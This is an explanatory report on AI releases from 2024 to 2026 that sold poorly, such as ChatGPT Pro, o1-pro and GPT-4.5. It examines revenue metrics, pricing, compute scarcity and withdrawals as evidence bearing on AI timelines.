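# Frontier AI releases that sold little, 2024 to 2026, and what they say about AI timelines

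## What counts as weak uptake, and how outsiders can see it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, earn the most from selling such models. A release is a new model, or a product built on one, that a developer offers to outside users. Since late 2024, several releases have won praise or made technical advances but then earned little or been withdrawn within months. For example, OpenAI launched the language model GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and announced about two months later that it would shut it down.

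People who forecast when AI will transform the economy watch revenue as a check on laboratory tests, because a firm that pays for a model month after month has presumably found a use for it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, treats the two companies' combined sales, by then above $100 billion a year, as a measure of how useful today's AI is. It adds that revenue pays for the chips behind the next models. If strong sales are evidence for short AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach stated milestones), weak sales should count as evidence too, and how much depends on why they were weak.

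### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Uptake is how many people or firms use a release, how often they use it, and what they pay for it. It is weak only relative to some benchmark, so even large sales can count as weak. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year. That was nearly 20% below the company's own plan for the quarter, according to an unnamed source in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

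Weak uptake can mean few users, low revenue, revenue below the cost of serving, or early withdrawal, and a release can have any one of these without the others. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter of 2026, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). More than a billion others used it without paying. Anthropic is closer to the opposite case. Its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), an account of the company's filing for its stock-market listing. Nine-month revenue was about $33 billion, so five buyers, too few to show up in a count of users, spent roughly $8 billion.

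A model can bring in large revenue and still cost more to serve than it earns. Most of the cost of serving is inference compute, the computing power used to answer users. Free users add to that cost without paying, and a subscriber on a flat monthly price may use more computing than the price covers. A developer that charges by use can set its price above its cost. Outsiders can seldom tell from company accounts whether a single release covers its serving cost. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, but that spending covers training as well as serving, across all of Anthropic's models.

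Early withdrawal is the easiest outcome to see but the hardest to interpret, because developers also retire heavily used models once a cheaper successor can do the same work.

### How developers earn money, and why they do not publish it by model

Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for a chatbot and whatever the developer bundles with it. Software makers connect their own programs to the model through an API and pay a token price, a charge per million tokens (word pieces) that the model reads or writes. Anthropic expects these pay-by-use sales to remain most of its revenue. OpenAI recently added advertising to ChatGPT, a business it puts at $3 billion a year.

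Many API sales go through a cloud provider. A company that already rents servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can buy Claude through the same account. The provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

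Almost no AI developer publishes revenue by model, partly because a subscription fee covers several models and products, and the company would have to make up a rule for dividing it among them. A developer does know what each model earns from API calls, but it has reason not to publish the figure because rivals could use it to work out the developer's prices and volumes. Anthropic's prospectus already lists as a risk that cloud providers, which also compete with it, can see its pricing and commercial terms.

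Until recently, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to publish accounts. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dates from 26 October 2026, while OpenAI has filed only confidentially and postponed its listing to 2027. Even the prospectus revealed little about individual models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) names four tiers of Claude (Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) but gives one revenue total for all of them. The product-level figures that do come out tend to be flattering. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year in early 2026, according to *Race to a Trillion* (aicentral, 2026), a commentator's newsletter. When a developer gives no figure for another product, that is only a mild hint that it sells less well, because developers rarely give figures at all.

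### Run rate

Most of the totals in the press are run rates. A run rate is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year; companies and journalists also call it annualized revenue. Anthropic's version has two parts, which Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews set out in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes:

run rate = 13 × (pay-by-use sales of the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription revenue)

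OpenAI's measure is similar, combining revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent use.

A fast-growing company's run rate is well above the revenue it has actually earned. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion but earned $4.59 billion that year. A single new release can distort run rate more, because curiosity is strongest in the first weeks. Suppose a model earns $10 million from API users in its first 28 days and $2 million in each 28-day period after that. Its run rate at the end of the first period is $130 million, but its revenue over the full year is $34 million, or less if the developer withdraws it before the year is over.

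### Two ways to book a cloud sale

OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, which Semafor puts at 20%.

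The difference depends on who counts as the seller. Anthropic regards itself as the primary provider, while OpenAI regards Microsoft as the provider for sales on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, according to The Decoder. OpenAI does not report everything net, though. It pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue and reports the total before that deduction. Earlier in 2026, a person familiar with the numbers told Semafor that gross booking would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate. The companies have argued over this, and in a leaked internal memo Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, accused Anthropic of inflating its figures. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* cites the episode as an example of how opaque private companies' revenue metrics are.

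How a company books cloud sales affects how weak a release looks. If customers spend $100 million on an OpenAI model through Azure, OpenAI's revenue rises by about $20 million, whereas the same spending on a Claude model through Amazon adds the full $100 million to Anthropic's revenue. Comparing a company with its own past is safer, but only while the share it sells through the clouds holds steady, and Anthropic's share changed.

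### The traces outsiders have

Most of the numbers come from leaks, which can be wrong even when the leakers have seen real documents. On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing sources familiar with OpenAI's finances, that the company's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The Financial Times then obtained documents that OpenAI had shared with investors, which showed a September run rate of almost $50 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*. Mint attributes the gap mainly to an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales on Anthropic's basis. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) adds that investors heard revenue had grown by 70%, applied this to a base of $40 billion, and got roughly $70 billion. If the 70% and the $50 billion are both right, the true base was about $29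 billion.

Leakers also have interests, and many are investors or people close to a funding round. They leak totals, so linking a total to a particular release is their own judgement. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the "lackluster debut" of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, for a run rate that was flat in October and November 2026. They may be right, but OpenAI had also been cutting prices aggressively, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) notes. In October it released a model at half the price of two others in its range, so customers could have been using more and paying the same.

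Company statements mislead by omission. When the Journal asked about the stall, OpenAI's spokesman talked about advertising and cybersecurity. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's reply to Fortune was about the same two businesses. Neither reply was about GPT-6.2. A prospectus is better evidence because the company is legally liable for its contents, but it describes the whole business rather than a single release.

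App-store trackers and web-traffic services are independent of the companies, but they measure usage and interest rather than sales. Epoch AI had to rely on them to estimate what Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, earned from outside customers in 2023 and 2024. It compared app downloads, monthly users and web page visits with the same counts for ChatGPT and Claude, assumed similar revenue per unit, and allowed for an error of up to a factor of five in either direction. Its results differed from other public estimates by 48% to 85%, compared with 0% to 15% for OpenAI and Anthropic, for which it could use reported revenue. Some of the bias is systematic, because other companies copy the format of OpenAI's API and programmers who pay OpenAI nothing still visit its documentation. Downloads of a consumer app show how many people tried it, but little about how many came back or paid.

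Shutdown notices are public and dated, but only some give low use as the reason. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists each of the company's deprecations, which are notices that it will shut off a model on a stated date. As of June 2026, OpenAI promised at least six months' notice for generally available models but warned that it might retire any model with "preview" in its name with as little as two weeks' notice, so preview models are partly designed to be short-lived. For a batch of older models in September 2025, OpenAI cited declining usage. For a batch in April 2026, it cited reliability and making it easier for developers to choose a model. The April batch included o1-pro, an expensive reasoning model, and a preview model for operating computers, but also five models from OpenAI's Codex coding line. Most of the listed models were not commercial failures.

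The replacements column is more informative. Nearly every retired model has a named successor, which suggests OpenAI still wanted the customers, but the column is blank for Sora 2, its video generator.

Partners have figures that the developers do not control, but each partner's figures cover only its own customers. Ramp, which manages company spending, found that Anthropic's share of its customers' AI spending rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in March 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 46% to 35%. Such data probably omits purchases made through cloud accounts, because the customer pays Amazon or Google. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through those accounts.

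### When chips are scarce

A product can have willing buyers and cover its costs but still be worth dropping because of the opportunity cost of compute, which is what the same chips would have earned or produced in their best other use. Suppose a video app earns $1.20 for each dollar of chip time, a coding agent earns $2, and the developer cannot get more chips. The app is profitable, but the coding agent would bring in 80 cents more for each dollar of chip time, so a manager who looks only at money will close the app. The better use may also be training the next model, which earns nothing for months.

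Computing power was scarce in 2026, at least for Anthropic. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* reports that the company names failure to secure enough of it as a major risk. In the third quarter, Anthropic took on $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which cost much more than multiyear contracts and were a main cause of its $567 million operating loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Since Anthropic was paying this premium, it had a use for any chips it could free up.

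Compute scarcity can also end. Many of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. If demand fell short, the opportunity cost of using the idle chips would fall towards zero, and even a weak product would be worth keeping. The same release, with the same users and price, could survive in one year and be withdrawn in another.

### Five explanations

Weak uptake has five candidate explanations, and more than one can apply to the same release. Limited capability means that the release could not do enough of what buyers wanted, whatever its test scores. Cost means that buyers would not pay the price, often because a cheaper model was nearly as good, or that serving the release cost the developer more than it brought in. Reliability is how often a system completes a task correctly when people try it repeatedly or under real conditions, and a release is too unreliable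 when users must check so much of its work that they save no time. Slow integration means that the release worked, but users had not yet made the changes to software, habits, permissions and organization of work that would make it useful. Supply limits mean that people wanted the release, but the developer rationed, restricted or withdrew it because it lacked chips or judged wide access unsafe.

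## High-priced plans and models, from ChatGPT Pro in December 2024 to late 2026

If cost keeps people from using advanced AI, the effect should be visible in plans that cost ten times the standard price. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Pro in early December 2024 for $200 a month, when ChatGPT Plus, its main subscription for individuals, cost $20 a month. Pro is a premium tier, meaning a subscription or model that costs far more than the standard one. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*, subscribers got unlimited use of o1, then the company's most capable model, as well as o1-mini, GPT-4o and a voice mode.

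They also got o1 pro mode. o1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and pro mode uses still more computing power on each question. OpenAI aimed the plan at researchers, engineers and others who rely on such models every day, and promised to add more features that need a lot of computing. Over the next three months, Pro subscribers were the first to get GPT-4.5 and Operator, an agent that works in a web browser.

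### A flat price and heavy users

About a month after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the company was losing money on Pro because subscribers were using the plan far more than expected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*, 2025). He had set the price himself and "thought we would make some money" (Invezz, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro is losing money, CEO Sam Altman admits*, 2025).

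The shortfall here was in profit margin. A flat fee fixes what OpenAI earns from a subscriber but not what the subscriber costs. Suppose 100 people each pay $200 a month and OpenAI expects each of them to use $120 of computing, for a total profit of $8,000. If 20 of them use $600 of computing instead, the bill rises from $12,000 to $21,600 and the plan loses $1,600. The price also attracts heavy users, since the people most willing to pay $200 for unlimited use are those who plan to use it a lot. Weak demand would have lowered costs, because idle subscribers cost almost nothing to serve.

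But heavy use under a flat fee is weaker evidence of demand than it looks. Once subscribers have paid, each further question is free, so they will ask it even if the answer is worth only a few cents to them. The subscriber with $600 of use has shown that he will pay $200 for it, and he might have used far less if charged the full cost. Altman also gave no figure for the loss, and an executive has reason to advertise heavy demand for his product.

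### How many people pay for Pro

The one revenue figure for Pro alone, from about the same time, is an estimate by the news site The Information of at least $25 million a month, which the site called conservative. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Pro generates at least $25 million per month for OpenAI* relays the estimate and adds that Pro was growing faster than OpenAI's enterprise business. At $200 each, that means about 125,000 subscribers, less than 1% of the 15.5 million paying ChatGPT subscribers that AIN's *OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT grew 30% in three months* (2025) reports for the end of 2024. OpenAI's total revenue at the start of 2025 was about $500 million a month, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Hits $12 Billion in Annualized Revenue*, so Pro was bringing in about 5% of it within weeks of going on sale.

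Later figures mostly leave out Pro or combine it with cheaper plans. By April 2025 ChatGPT had more than 20 million subscribers and was earning $415 million a month from them, but AIN notes that this estimate excludes Pro and the enterprise plans. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030* (2025) reports that about 35 million people paid for Plus or Pro in July 2025, but doesn't give separate figures for the two plans.

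OpenAI's forecast from the start of 2026 is more useful, because it implies an upper limit on the number of Pro subscribers. The company expected 122 million consumer subscribers that year, The Information reported in April. Of these, 112 million would be on ChatGPT Go, a plan with advertising that costs $8 a month in the United States, and Plus would shrink to about 9 million. The number of Pro subscribers would double but stay below 1% of the total, which implies fewer than about 1.2 million in 2026 and 610,000 in 2025.

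Those numbers are much smaller than 112 million, but at US prices each Pro subscriber pays as much as ten Plus subscribers or 25 Go subscribers. In the forecast, Plus would earn about $180 million a month, which Pro would match with 900,000 subscribers. If Pro's share was close to 1%, it would have earned more than Plus, which was OpenAI's main product until recently. But "less than 1%" could also mean 300,000 people, in which case Pro would have earned much less than Plus.

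Average revenue gives a rough check on the 2025 ceiling for Pro subscribers. OpenAI earned about $23 a month per paying user before the shift to Go, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI targets 122Mn ChatGPT subscribers by 2026 with new $8 plan push* (2026). In 2025 it had 44 million Plus and 3 million Go subscribers, according to *OpenAI projects ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to drop by 80%* from Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the AI industry. At US prices, those subscribers would average about $19 a month. Adding 600,000 people at $200 raises the average to about $21.50, so a Pro count near the ceiling fits the $23 figure better than a very small one. The remaining gap may come from business seats or a different way of averaging, and the check is too rough to give a count.

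OpenAI announced on 2 December 2026 that it had passed 100 million paying users, Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports. The total covers both consumer and business plans, and OpenAI gave no breakdown. In February it had reported 50 million subscribers and more than 9 million paid business accounts, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*. If the December total was only just above 100 million, it was about 20 million below the consumer forecast, even with business accounts included. The shortfall is weak evidence about Pro sales, because the missing subscribers could be on any plan and almost all of the expected growth was in Go.

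ChatGPT Pro attracted few subscribers from the start, but it did well on revenue. It did badly on cost for a while because subscribers used it so heavily.

### o1-pro in the API

On 19 March 2025 OpenAI began selling o1-pro through its API, where developers pay per token, so heavy use cannot cause the same kind of loss. It charged $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens, with batch jobs at half price, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's o1 Pro now available to developers*. Ordinary o1 cost $15 and $60 (Crouse 2025, *Have Some Spare Cash?*). At o1-pro's standard rate, the $200 monthly price of ChatGPT Pro buys about 333,000 output tokens, including hidden reasoning.

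AnotherWrapper's *o1-pro Pricing* (2026) gives the example of an API request that reads 100,000 tokens, roughly a short novel, and writes 20,000. It costs $15 for the input and $12 for the output, or $27 in total, so $200 covers seven such requests. A developer who makes ten a day for 20 working days would pay $5,400. A ChatGPT Pro subscriber would pay $200 for the same work, and OpenAI would make money on that subscriber only if serving the requests cost it less than 4% of its API price.

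Few subscribers are as active as the one in the example, and o1 pro mode in ChatGPT may have used less computing per answer than the API model. But a subscriber a tenth as active, whose usage would cost $540 at API prices, would still be unprofitable if computing made up 40% of the API price. A few people as active as the one in the example can cancel out the profit from many ordinary subscribers.

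o1-pro had drawbacks besides its price. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI platform*, notes that it could not stream, so users had to wait for the full answer. It was also the first OpenAI model available only through the new Responses API, so developers whose tools used the older interface had to rewrite them to try it. Developers who passed it over may have done so because of the price, the wait or the extra work.

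Three months later, OpenAI released o1-pro's successor, o3-pro, at $20 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, about 87% cheaper. Microsoft (2025) charged the same on Azure from 19 June. *OpenAI debuts o3-pro*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI cut the price of the ordinary o3 model by 80% at the same time. o3-pro still cost ten times as much as o3, the same ratio as between o1-pro and o1. Because OpenAI cut both prices, cheaper serving or competition across the whole range explains the cuts at least as well as poor sales of o1-pro. A cut to the premium price alone would have suggested that o1-pro had sold badly.

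The same article describes o1-pro as already deprecated in June 2025, yet AnotherWrapper still found it on OpenAI's price list at $150 and $600 on 25 August 2026. OpenAI didn't give formal notice until its April 2026 batch, so it probably steered buyers to o3-pro in 2025 and kept o1-pro running for existing users. Hardly anyone starting a new project would have had reason to pay seven and a half times as much for the older model. OpenAI has not said how much o1-pro earned, and the figure can't be worked out from the price history.

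### Rival plans, and agents at $2,000 to $20,000 a month

Other developers soon set prices in the same range. In April 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Max at $100 or $200 a month, for five or twenty times the use that its $20 plan allowed. In May Google launched AI Ultra at about $250 a month, which bundled higher limits on its Gemini models with video tools and storage. In July xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began charging $300 a month for SuperGrok Heavy, with access to the strongest version of its Grok 4 model.

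Prices and launch dates show what a company hoped to sell, not how much it sold. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it disclosed about 40 million customers but did not separate consumer from business accounts, according to Mediasat. That total doesn't show how many people subscribe to Claude Max, and the prices of Google's AI Ultra and xAI's SuperGrok Heavy don't allow even a rough estimate of their subscribers. One small sign of demand is that OpenAI added a $100 version of Pro in 2026, matching the lower of Anthropic's two prices. OpenAI probably saw buyers for a plan between $20 and $200, although it may simply have wanted to stop them from going to Anthropic.

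Press reports in March 2025 said that OpenAI also planned much higher prices for agents, charging $2,000 a month for those that assisted highly paid office workers, $10,000 for a software-development agent and $20,000 for one that could support PhD-level research. The top price comes to $240,000 a year, close to what an employer pays for an experienced researcher. OpenAI apparently had the price of labour in mind, but the cost of computing was also a reason to charge more. At o1-pro's rates, the person making ten large requests a day was already spending $5,400 a month, and an agent that ran all day could have used far more computing.

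No plan at those prices appears in OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, which in late September 2026 listed individual plans at $100, $200 and $500. The list would not include sales under private contracts, so it cannot rule them out. OpenAI did sell cheaper agents to the public. Its dots, always-on assistants that each get a cloud computer for web tasks, came with Pro and some business plans in September 2026 and reached the $20 Plus plan in December. Enterprise customers can use them at no extra charge until 13 January 2027. This pricing shows that OpenAI chose to use agents to sell subscriptions rather than charge the equivalent of a salary for each one. It does not show that the more expensive agents would have failed, because dots handle email, calendars and errands, which are far from PhD-level research.

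Some companies spend more than $20,000 a month on AI, and Anthropic's five largest customers spend far more. But Anthropic makes most of its sales by the token, so a buyer can start small and spend more as the work proves useful. A firm paying a fixed $20,000 a month would have had to commit before it knew whether the agent could do the job.

### Astra, the September 2026 pause and the $500 plan

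On 10 September 2026 OpenAI had to pause new sign-ups and upgrades for its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand was too high, according to Osmonbekov (2026), *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*. The cause was GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer desktop and uses up a subscriber's allowance faster than its predecessor. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads product work at OpenAI, called demand "unprecedented" and said the $200 plan put the most strain on the company's systems. Existing subscribers kept their accounts, and newcomers could still buy the $100 plan.

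OpenAI had also paused sign-ups for its $20 plan in November 2023. The 2026 shortage came after it had expanded its computing capacity more than ninefold, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. That shortage limited how many subscribers OpenAI could serve, whereas in January 2025 it could serve its subscribers but lost money doing so.

The $200 plan returned on 30 September with about half its previous allowance, measured at API prices, according to *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026). The allowance for Codex, the coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, which handles longer professional tasks, fell from 20 times that of Plus to 10 times, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT now has a $500 monthly plan with 8x faster computing*. The weekly limit on messages to the GPT-6 Pro model fell from 200 to 100. Existing subscribers could keep the old limits through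 29 October.

The change is a steep price rise for heavy users. A Pro subscriber used to pay ten times the price of Plus for 20 times the use, so each Plus-sized allowance cost $10. Each now costs $20, the same as on Plus.

OpenAI's explanation is that its models have become more efficient. Keverenge reports that the company had recently cut API prices with two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, so each dollar of allowance goes further. OpenAI also dropped the five-hour usage limit on the $200 plan and, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, promised not to bring it back. Whether subscribers gain depends on which model they use. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to Astra in coding and computer use at a fifth of the cost, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI wants $500 a month for ChatGPT now*. If the allowance runs down in proportion to cost, subscribers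 who move all their work from Astra to Sol can do two and a half times as much as before, while those who stay with Astra can do half as much.

That comparison also shows that the market for the very best model may become narrow, because many tasks will not need it when a model at a fifth of the cost is nearly as good. OpenAI is responding partly by selling speed. At the end of September it introduced Pro 500, a $500 plan with the highest limits of any individual plan and an Ultrafast setting that runs Astra eight times faster, at up to 300 tokens a second. A coding job that would take 40 minutes could finish in about five if the model's writing speed is the limiting factor.

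Some people who use the $200 plan for work told Business Insider that it was worth the money, and others called it a necessary cost for their small businesses, according to Antena 3's *Noul abonament la ChatGPT costă 500 de dolari pe lună*. They were describing the plan with its old allowance, and people who have kept paying for a plan are likely to be satisfied with it.

OpenAI has not said how many people subscribe to the $500 plan. One percent of the company's run rate of about $50 billion is $500 million a year, which would take about 83,000 people on the plan. That is roughly one in 420 of the 35 million people who, according to Constantin, use Work and Codex each week. The plan could therefore have attracted tens of thousands of subscribers, an excellent result at that price, without changing total revenue enough for outsiders to notice.

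## GPT-4.5 in the API, February to July 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, to ChatGPT Pro subscribers and API developers on 27 February 2025. On 14 April, it announced that it would withdraw the model from the API, and it did so on 14 July, 137 days after the launch. A high price can't be the whole explanation for the withdrawal, because o1-pro, which cost twice as much for input tokens and four times as much for output tokens, was still on sale more than a year later.

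### A larger model without trained reasoning

OpenAI builds a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token in a vast body of text. In post-training, OpenAI shapes how the model answers. For most models before late 2024, post-training used about a hundredth as much computing as pretraining. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly because of larger pretraining. OpenAI's reasoning models, beginning with o1, improved because of a different kind of post-training.

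GPT-4.5 had much more pretraining and no training in step-by-step reasoning, so it answered straight away. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI described pretraining and reasoning as complementary and predicted that larger pretrained models would later become a better base for reasoning.

OpenAI has not said how large the model is. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said the training run needed more computing than any one cluster of chips could supply, so his team spread it over several clusters, "aiming for another 10x jump" (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). Epoch AI estimated the cost of the run partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of $400 million to $500 million. The low ends together give about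 $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion, though all three assumptions are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

On the day of the launch, Altman called GPT-4.5 "a giant, expensive model" that "won't crush benchmarks", but also the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person. He said OpenAI was out of GPUs, the chips that run its models, and that subscribers to the $20 Plus plan would have to wait until the company added tens of thousands more the following week (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman*, 2025).

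### What the extra pretraining bought

The scores below come from OpenAI's April post *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, in which OpenAI also announced the withdrawal. It lists GPT-4.5 beside GPT-4o (then the standard model), the reasoning models o1 and the smaller o3-mini, and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI offered as a replacement.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
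| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 69.5% | 46.0% | 75.7% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 13.1% | 74.3% | 87.3% | 48.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 38.0% | 33.2% | 41.0% | 49.3% | 54.6% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs, by value) | $186,000 | $163,000 | $160,000 | $90,000 | $176,000 |
| OpenAI's hard instruction-following test | 54.0% | 29.2% | 51.3% | 50.0% | 49.1% |
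| Graphwalks (tracing links through a long text) | 72.3% | 41.7% | 62.0% | 51.0% | 61.7% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all six tests, often by a wide margin, so the extra computing did improve the model. But o3-mini scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.5 in mathematics, and both reasoning models beat it in science, so anyone who wanted a model for hard technical problems already had better choices.

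GPT-4.5 did lead on freelance programming, the closest of these tests to paid work, and on following complicated instructions. It also answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, compared with 47% for the best of the three other OpenAI models on the launch chart. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's on 57% to 63% of queries. These advantages are useful in a chatbot, but a developer would have had trouble measuring some of them, such as tone, before deciding to pay.

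These numbers all come from OpenAI, and they vary with the test set-up. The company reported that o3-mini scored 61% on SWE-bench Verified in February and 49.3% in April. The April post also lists GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4.5 on that test as 26.6 points, but the table in that post implies 16.6.

OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" in the system card, a safety report released with the model, and reported that it scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. METR, a research group that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, had access to an early version for a week. It estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks of about 30 minutes half the time, and found that the model performed better than GPT-4o but worse than o1.

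### The price of one call

GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*. GPT-4.1 costs $2 and $8. Consider a call in which the model reads 10,000 tokens, about 15 pages of text, and writes 1,000:

- GPT-4.5: 10,000 × $75/1,000,000 + 1,000 × $150/1,000,000 = $0.75 + $0.15 = $0.90
- GPT-4.1: 10,000 × $2/1,000,000 + 1,000 × $8/1,000,000 = $0.02 + $0.008 = $0.028

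An API call with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost 90 cents on GPT-4.5, about 32 times as much as on GPT-4.1. The same call cost 3.5 cents on GPT-4o, which developers were already using when GPT-4.5 came out and which charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4.5 was therefore about 26 times as expensive as GPT-4o.

Ninety cents is a small price for one important answer, such as a difficult letter, but the charges add up quickly in software that calls the model repeatedly. A coding agent that takes 50 steps and rereads 10,000 tokens at each would cost $45 on GPT-4.5 and $1.40 on GPT-4.1. OpenAI's discounts for repeated input, 50% for GPT-4.5 and 75% for GPT-4.1, widened the relative gap. With all of the input discounted, the 50 steps would cost about $26 on GPT-4.5 and 65 cents on GPT-4.1.

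OpenAI's launch post recommended GPT-4.5 for writing help, coaching, brainstorming, multi-step coding and automating complex tasks. The price mattered least for writing and coaching, where a person reads each answer, but it was a serious obstacle for multi-step automation, where businesses might have bought the most tokens.

In the launch post, OpenAI also called GPT-4.5 a research preview and wrote that it had not decided whether to keep serving the model in the API, because it had to balance supporting existing models against building new ones. It asked developers to report any unique value they found. The warning that OpenAI might withdraw the model probably reduced uptake by itself, because a firm that spends weeks testing and adjusting its product around one model wants to know that the model will still be available in a year.

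### The notice and the protests

The April notice surprised few people. Willison wrote that GPT-4.5 was, "as expected", "not long for this world". OpenAI said it was withdrawing the model because GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many key capabilities, at much lower cost and with less delay. A spokesperson also told TechCrunch that the company was doing so "to prioritize building future models" (reprinted by Ammon News).

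The claim about performance is defensible but selective. The April post gives scores for both models on 24 results. GPT-4.5 leads on 16 of them, GPT-4.1 leads on seven, and they tie on one. Six of GPT-4.5's leads are smaller than one percentage point, so "similar" is fair for those. GPT-4.1's largest leads are in software repair, mathematics and finding one of several near-identical passages in a long text. GPT-4.5's largest leads are in following instructions and tracing links through long documents. A developer of coding tools who switched to GPT-4.1 saved about 97% of the bill and lost nothing beyond the work of switching. Someone who needed a model to keep track of many instructions at once lost some performance.

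In *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, several developers asked the company to raise the price and keep the model. One suggested doubling the price and leaving a couple of machines on standby. Another used GPT-4.5 to teach young people because it could encourage a student and still mark physics and mathematics fairly. A third reported that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o in private tests but fell far short of GPT-4.5.

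People protested again in June, when OpenAI emailed a reminder of the withdrawal and many took it for a new decision. Ben Hyak, co-founder of Raindrop.AI, which monitors AI products, called the withdrawal "tragic" and said that GPT-4.5 and o3 were the models he used most (VentureBeat, 2025).

People who complain about a shutdown are the ones who liked the product, so the thread is weak evidence of how many other developers tried GPT-4.5 and gave up on it. One user who replied early was sorry to see the model go but had hesitated to use it because of the cost. Another expected interest to collapse within weeks anyway, when OpenAI stopped giving developers $75 of free tokens a day in exchange for their prompts and the model's answers. If many developers were calling GPT-4.5 on free tokens, the number of calls would overstate how much they were willing to pay. But OpenAI was getting training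 data in return, which would not show up as revenue.

### A longer life in ChatGPT

GPT-4.5 reached Plus subscribers in March 2025 and remained in ChatGPT after OpenAI withdrew it from the API in July. According to AI Toolbox's *When Was ChatGPT 4.5 Retired?*, a third-party timeline, GPT-4.5 disappeared from the list of models for Plus and Team subscribers when GPT-5 came out on 7 August, but Pro subscribers could still choose it as a legacy model. Users in the forum thread also reported that GPT-4.5 had vanished from their accounts after GPT-5 launched.

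On 28 May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on 27 June, as one of several "older models with limited usage", according to its *Model Release Notes*. *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* gives the actual retirement date as 26 June. GPT-4.5 was available for 16 months in ChatGPT and four and a half months in the API.

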